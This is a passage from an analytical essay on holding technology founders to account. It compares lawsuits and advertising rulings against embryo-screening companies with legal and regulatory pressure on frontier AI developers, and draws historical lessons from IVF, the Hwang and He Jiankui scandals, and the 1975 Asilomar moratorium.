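NAD cannot fine anyone. Its main threat is to refer a company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government agency that enforces consumer protection law. BBB National Programs describes how the company Next Health permanently dropped some claims but stood by the others and declined to provide the statement that NAD's procedures require, so NAD sent the case to the FTC.

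The ruling concerned how Nucleus advertised its predictions, not whether it could sell them. By late September the company was promoting a gain of 14 IQ points, and in December CBS News still listed intelligence among the traits Nucleus offered to predict.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has had more visible success with fertility clinics. It resumed monitoring them in September 2024, using AI to find suspicious ads, and reports that 96.7 percent of the ads it assessed now follow its rules on misleading claims. British clinics also need a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which joined the ASA in warning them in 2021. A clinic that ignores the ASA therefore risks antagonizing its licensing body, while Nucleus has no equivalent regulator for its scores.

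### Patients who cannot prove a wrong result

The main embryo-test lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 concern chromosome counting, known as PGT-A, rather than polygenic scores. In *Tyman v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc*, women accused a fertility chain of marketing PGT-A deceptively. Judge S. Kato Crews of the US District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed the case in June 2026 because the judge found no concrete harm to the women, which federal courts require to hear a case. None of them had claimed that her own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy (Capriel, 2026, *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*).

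He did not decide whether the marketing was true. He dismissed the case without prejudice, which generally leaves plaintiffs free to sue again (Mealey's, *Colorado Federal Judge Agrees To Dismiss Suit Alleging Embryo Tests Were Faulty*, 2026). In July the women asked him to reconsider, arguing that the test's design made his requirement "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy" (Mealey's, *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests*, 2026). The company opposed the request in August (Mealey's, *Company Urges Court To Reject Bid To Revive PGT-A False Advertising*, 2026).

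The women have a point. If a laboratory reports an abnormal number of chromosomes, the clinic will usually not transfer the embryo, so nobody learns whether it would have become a healthy child. If the laboratory reports a normal embryo and the pregnancy fails, a testing error is only one of many possible causes. Theranos customers could at least have another laboratory test their blood.

The company can also reasonably argue that a patient whose test was correct and who had a healthy baby may have received what she paid for. But if the company sold the test on claims it could not support, she may have paid for something she would otherwise have refused. In other kinds of false-advertising cases, courts often accept that lost money as a harm.

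Other plaintiffs have had similar difficulties. A Delaware judge rejected a suit against the laboratory network Ovation because no plaintiff said she had failed to become pregnant, miscarried or experienced a medically compromised pregnancy (Bloomberg Law's *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit*, 2025). In California, a court dismissed two women's suit because they had not described the alleged misrepresentations specifically enough (Mealey's *False Advertising Suit Against IVF Embryo-Testing Company Dismissed*, 2025).

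Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that defended the Colorado chain, says more suits are on the way. In March three customers sued Genomic Prediction, which performed the first polygenic screening and later helped Nucleus bring its embryo service to market. Their complaint, *Anderson et al. v. Genomic Prediction, Inc. et al*, is about PGT-A and seeks to recover the money customers lost because of allegedly misleading advertising. Even a suit that fails can be expensive. In May an Illinois judge ruled that an insurer did not have to cover another company facing a class action over how it advertised an IVF test (Bloomberg Law, *Berkshire Insurer Wins Bid Over IVF Testing Class Suit Coverage*, 2026).

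A customer would find it harder still to prove a polygenic score wrong. If a company gives an embryo a low risk of schizophrenia and the child develops it, the score may have been accurate, because low risk is not zero risk. Only a large group can settle the matter. Suppose a company says screening cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly

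7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

screened children and as many unscreened ones, and they would have to follow them well into adulthood.

Migliaccio & Rathod's *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* invites customers of both companies to join a possible class action over their polygenic scores. They would do better to challenge what the companies said about their evidence than what happened to a particular child, because experts can already check whether a score explains 19 percent of the variation in IQ among siblings. Martschenko and Trejo, writing in Live Science (2026), complained that little compels companies to disclose the studies behind their services. A lawsuit that survived an early motion to dismiss could force them to disclose those studies.

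State officials can avoid the problem of proving individual harm. In 2017 Theranos agreed to pay $4.65 million to refund its Arizona customers after the state's attorney general took up their case, and no customer had to show that their own test result was wrong. An attorney general who thought an embryo company's advertising was misleading could try the same approach.

### Using founders' words against them

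In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

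The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company meant to mislead. In an earlier case, DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," and the FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. The FTC would also have a strong case against a company that falsely claimed to have tested a model in a particular way. Its case would be much weaker against a founder who says that AI might end most disease.

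On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

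The nonprofits use the founders' warnings as evidence that the companies know their work is dangerous and continue anyway. They do not accuse the founders of lying. Courts generally let one side in a case use the other side's statements against it, but a warning proves only what a founder said, and perhaps believed. The nonprofits still have to show that the danger is real enough, and the companies' conduct unfair enough, for a judge to stop an industry that Congress has chosen not to stop, and they seem unlikely to succeed.

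The suit is also awkward for both sides. A plaintiff who thinks extinction warnings are marketing cannot easily use them as evidence of danger. A company defending itself may want to call its founder's warnings speculation, which would be hard to do if it also uses them to attract careful researchers or to ask for new laws.

### Would founders say less?

Liability for warnings could make founders keep quiet about dangers. The nonprofits sued Meta as well, but they can hardly quote Zuckerberg's dismissal of AI fears as an admission. Founders' lawyers will tell them to say nothing about dangers if plaintiffs can use warnings, but not silence, as evidence.

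A little liability might nevertheless make warnings more believable. Under the costly-signal test, a warning is no evidence of sincerity if it costs a founder $50 million and brings in $100 million of publicity. If it also carries $100 million in expected legal costs, an insincere founder loses $50 million by giving it. A founder who believes the warning, and values the harm avoided at $500 million, still gains $450 million. But if the expected legal costs rise to $600 million, the sincere founder also has a reason to stay quiet. Courts cannot set legal costs this precisely, and a sincere warning may well carry more legal risk than an insincere one, because it comes with detailed evidence of what the company knew.

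Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the risk of being sued over their forecasts. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, found that firms issued more forecasts after a 1995 law gave them protection from such lawsuits. The forecasts were mostly of sales and earnings, so founders worried about catastrophe may behave differently.

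Staying silent also carries legal risks. A listed company must tell investors about important dangers, and a manufacturer that hides a known hazard from customers can be liable for the resulting injuries. Liability would therefore probably change how founders warn more than whether they do. Instead of publishing a frank essay, a founder might have lawyers draft a paragraph within 90 pages of risks, where the public is less likely to read it.

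Lawmakers could reduce this problem by borrowing from the rules of evidence. In federal court, an injured person generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, because owners might otherwise leave the hazard in place. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a public safety warning as proof of fault but still let them use internal test results. Sincere founders would have good reason to support it. Critics would probably object that it lets a company present itself as responsible and then avoid the consequences.

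### Testing, registers and public examination

Outside testing can check founders' claims about what AI models and embryo scores do now, much as the law can, but without waiting for somebody to sue. Amodei and some members of Congress want evaluators inside AI companies, who could check whether a model behaves as its maker says. Outside researchers could do the same for embryo scores. No test today can settle what a model will do in 2036, but people who think promises serve those who make them should still favor testing, along with strict advertising rules, as long as the company does not choose the testers or control what they publish.

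A register of forecasts could help hold founders to their future predictions. Before a founder announced a prediction, an independent body would record its date, scope, probability and criterion for success, and later publish the result. Medicine offers an encouraging precedent. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart and lung trials published before and after 2000, when researchers began registering such trials in advance. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Registration stopped researchers from picking whichever outcome looked best, though other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

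People who defend founders as sincere forecasters should prefer a register of forecasts to the other remedies, because it would protect honest founders whose forecasts fail and expose founders who never give a testable date. Evasive founders would not sign up voluntarily, but large investors could require them to do so before investing.

Neither method asks whether people want the future on offer. Vision assessment does. It is a branch of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects for the benefit of lawmakers and the public, and the German philosopher Armin Grunwald has been its leading advocate. It has three steps, which Siddiqui's prediction that embryo screening will become the normal way to have a baby can illustrate:

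1. Analysts separate the vision's factual claims from its values and ask who is missing from it. Siddiqui assumes that IVF will be affordable and scores useful. She also assumes that parents ought to reduce genetic risk when they can. Disabled people, and women who would rather not go through egg collection, have little place in the picture.
2. Experts evaluate the claims. At today's average price of $20,000, one IVF cycle for each of the 3.6 million US births a year would cost $72 billion. Screening five embryos per birth at Orchid's price would add $45 billion.
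3. Organizers take the results to citizens, patients and officials, who discuss whether they want this future, what they would change and what else the money could buy.

If promises help create the future they describe, this examination has to come early. By the time a court rules on a promise, companies have spent the money, clinics have trained their staff, and the alternatives may have gone unfunded for years. A panel that met now could still affect which research governments pay for.

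Vision assessment cannot make a founder do anything, and its findings depend heavily on who selects the panel. It can also add to the hype it examines, because a formal public inquiry makes a speculative idea look important. Nordmann's complaint about wasted ethical attention applies here, though organizers could partly answer it by taking the second step first and dropping any vision whose factual claims have little support.

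## Is reproductive biotechnology a fair comparison for AI?

In October 2026, as some AI leaders called for a slowdown, Fountain (2026) raised the possibility in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* that they could follow an example from genetics. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules. The comparison is attractive because both industries promise to change what people are or can do, and ask for trust before anyone can see the results.

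AI and reproductive biotechnology also share investors. D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that Sam Altman invested early in Genomic Prediction and that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has backed embryo screening. Founders Fund has also invested in OpenAI. This suggests that both visions appeal to the same people, though it doesn't make the risks similar.

Two very different technologies can still be worth comparing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology for purposes that do not require the two to be alike. For example, regulators can use a past failure to work out what questions to ask. But predicting how AI companies would respond to a rule taken from genetics requires a close look at how the two fields differ.

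### Where the industries differ

| | Frontier AI | Embryo screening | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people can test the product | Within days or months | DNA reading at birth, disease predictions after decades | DNA damage within days, a child's health after decades |
| Who bears the worst harm | Potentially everyone | The child and parents | The child, parents and descendants |
| Law before the product | No general ban | No US ban, some European bans | Bans or funding limits in about 70 countries |
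| Money raised | Over $81 billion in Anthropic's share sale alone | Tens of millions of dollars | Almost $30 million for Preventive |
| Revenue | About $50 billion a year at OpenAI | Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo | None |

Mistaken claims about AI products should come to light much sooner than mistaken claims about embryo selection, except for founders' most distant promises and warnings. A developer that releases a model every three months gives outsiders 40 chances in a decade to compare its claims with results. Parents who choose an embryo today for its low risk of a disease that usually appears at 60 will have to wait until about 2087 to see whether their child develops it.

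The industries also differ in how widely harm can spread. Suppose an edited person and every later carrier have two children, each with a one in two chance of inheriting the edit. On average there will be one carrier in each generation, so a mistake could stay in the family for a long time without spreading widely. But someone can copy an AI model, along with any flaws in it, onto thousands of computers in a day.

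Under existing law, founders of embryo-editing companies must persuade Congress to act before they can run a trial, whereas AI and embryo-screening companies can continue unless their opponents persuade Congress to stop them.

Anthropic's share sale raised about 2,700 times as much as Preventive did. A biologist who paused in 1974 lost some months of work, but an AI company that paused would also have customers to keep and bills to pay. At the average rate of its computing contracts, Anthropic would owe about $21 billion over a six-month pause, even if it didn't use the computers.

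### IVF and the fear of damaged children

The British researchers Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy promised only that IVF would let women with blocked fallopian tubes have children. Critics feared that the children would be deformed and that people would begin to manufacture babies. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work in 1971, partly because it doubted that IVF was safe. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that nobody could ethically find out whether it was, because the first real test would be on a child.

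Louise Brown was born healthy in July 1978. A Gallup poll taken within weeks found that about 60 percent of Americans approved of IVF. More than ten million IVF births have followed. Britain did not put clinics and embryo research under a licensing authority until it passed a law in 1990. The United States never created an equivalent authority, but a 1992 law required clinics to report their success rates.

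The births of healthy children dispelled the fear that IVF would cause deformities, but they could not dispel the fear that parents would start choosing among possible children, which IVF later made practical. Similarly, an AI product that works well for millions of people may calm fears about its safety without settling how it will affect jobs or the distribution of power.

### Hwang's stem cells

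The announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 raised fears of cloned babies, but also hopes for new medical treatments. Doctors might clone a patient's cell into an early embryo and take stem cells from it to replace damaged tissue without provoking the patient's immune system. Many governments banned the cloning of babies. South Korea's ban took effect in 2005, under a law that still allowed research on cloned embryos.

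In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, including 11 sets matched to patients. South Korea issued a stamp showing a person rising from a wheelchair. When journalists at the broadcaster MBC questioned his work, viewers protested angrily and advertisers left their program. But young scientists soon found duplicated photographs in his results, and in January 2006 a university panel concluded that he had fabricated data. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from junior researchers. A court convicted him in 2009 of embezzlement and of breaking the bioethics law. South Korea also tightened its rules on egg donation.

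While the public worried about cloned babies, the people who suffered were women who provided eggs and patients given false hope. This fits Brown's warning that hype can draw attention to the wrong dangers. The goal of making patient-matched stem cells was achievable. Scientists made them from ordinary human skin cells in 2007, and another team made them from cloned embryos in 2013.

Hwang's fraud lasted less than two years because he had lied about existing cells, which others could check, just as outsiders can check a released AI model. But exposure did not end the sale of unproven stem-cell treatments. The FDA sued a group of California clinics in 2018 but did not win a permanent injunction until 2026, according to *At last* (Foong, 2026).

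### The edited twins

He Jiankui, who had founded a DNA-sequencing company, promised children who could resist HIV. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Other scientists feared that such editing could cause unintended damage and lead to designer babies. The fathers in his study had HIV, but clinics could already keep them from passing it on by washing their sperm, so the editing exposed the twins to a new risk for little benefit. His data showed that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people.

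Chinese guidelines had prohibited such experiments since 2003 but carried no serious penalty. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China's criminal code has specifically covered the implantation of edited embryos since 2021. The outrage did not deter founders for long, since Preventive and Manhattan Project both appeared in 2025.

Scientists had tried to prevent these births. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a 2015 meeting on embryo editing that organizers modeled on the biologists' meeting of 1975, with more attention to ethics. Participants afterward urged researchers not to attempt births from edited embryos, but He Jiankui went ahead. David Baltimore, who had helped organize the 1975 meeting, called the births a failure of self-regulation.

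### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

The 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, concerned recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different sources. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy to a 1971 plan by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg wanted to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

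In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or let them make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The following February about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met to decide how to resume. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment. Sydney Brenner, a British participant, also pressed for disabled microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory. Only four or five people, including James Watson, voted against the final statement. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

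In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) defend the Asilomar conference, which they helped organize. They write that scientists universally observed the moratorium, that millions of later experiments caused no documented harm to public health, and that officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar to argue that careful controls on AI need not hold back progress.

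The clean safety record since Asilomar doesn't show that scientists' own rules will contain a serious danger. Berg and Singer say that the people who saw no risk in the experiments turned out to be right. If so, the rules had little to prevent. Asilomar is still good evidence that a field can flourish after temporary limits.

### Who chose the risks

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes three competing memories of Asilomar: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, and as an elitist meeting that shut others out. The science scholar Benjamin Hurlbut makes a version of the last criticism in *Taking responsibility* (2025), arguing that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust."

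An earlier essay, *CRISPR Democracy*, gives his reasons. In it, Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) argue that the scientists at Asilomar reduced the question to the risks they knew best, mainly accidental escape from a laboratory. The agenda excluded ethics and biosecurity, and participants did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private. Fredrickson adds that a letter demanding public participation circulated at the meeting, but participants never formally discussed it. Jasanoff and her colleagues see the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public taking up issues that Asilomar had left out.

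Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately left ethics out of the 1975 Asilomar conference because time was short and the applications were remote. That is reasonable for human embryos, since the first gene-edited children were born 43 years later. It is less convincing for genetically modified crops, which reached shops in the 1990s, because nobody had set a date for returning to the omitted questions.

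Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to prove, because the mad cow crisis of 1996 also damaged Europeans' trust in official assurances about food, just as genetically modified crops were arriving. Wider participation also might not have led to different laboratory rules. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let the work proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards. This supports Hurlbut's belief that ordinary people can judge such questions and suggests that scientists had less to fear from asking them than they might have thought.

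His criticism also applies to AI, although the risks emphasized are different. The scientists of 1975 concentrated on immediate laboratory hazards and put off the larger social questions, whereas AI founders talk a great deal about the largest and least certain danger. In both cases, the people building the technology had unusual influence over which risks were taken seriously.

### What AI can borrow

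AI has had its own Asilomar conference. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held it in 2017, and it produced 23 voluntary principles, which Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed. One states that self-improving AI "must be subject to strict safety and control measures," but doesn't specify any. Blue and Hogan argue that the principles strengthened the industry's control over AI policy. That is difficult to show, but the principles evidently restrained nobody. The institute cited them in March 2023 when it called for a six-month pause, and the leading developers did not pause.

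Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) helps to explain why. The scientists who made the 1975 statement committed themselves to following it, so NIH had something definite to turn into official rules. A fiftieth-anniversary meeting produced 27 "entreaties," which were mostly requests for other people to act and needed support from only 10 percent of participants. By this standard, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models is more useful to a regulator than Amodei's general appeal for a slowdown, because a law can set a specific number of days.

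Even a definite commitment may not hold among competitors. Fountain calls the AI slowdown a collective action problem, in which no company wants to slow down unless every company does. Suppose two companies each gain 5 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if both paused. A penalty of 3 for racing would make pausing the better choice whether or not the other company races.

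NIH could impose something like that penalty because it could withhold grants from scientists who broke its rules. Frontier AI companies don't depend on government grants, so a government would need a law or control over their chips to penalize them. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also stresses that the 1970s scientists collaborated across universities, while most AI developers work for private companies. But recombinant DNA research was already becoming commercial in 1975. Stanford had applied for a patent on the main recombinant DNA method during the moratorium, and one of the method's inventors, Herbert Boyer, attended Asilomar and co-founded the company Genentech the next year. Blue and Hogan report that when many of the original organizers met again in 2000, the attendees agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology,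 partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

The moratorium's design is still worth copying. It covered specific experiments, the people doing the work joined it, and a meeting to reconsider it was due within months. A pause may even be easier to arrange in AI than in embryo editing, where He Jiankui needed only a small team to defy his colleagues. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources, so fewer participants would have to agree. That advantage is limited as long as the best downloadable models are only months behind the frontier.

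The way the Asilomar rules were relaxed is a poor guide for AI. Biologists spent years studying the same weakened strain of *E. coli*, so each safe experiment helped them judge the risks of the next. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a model's good safety record may be little evidence that its successor is safe. They also lose more from containment, because they can't sell a model that never leaves the laboratory, whereas biologists could still do useful research with a disabled bacterium.
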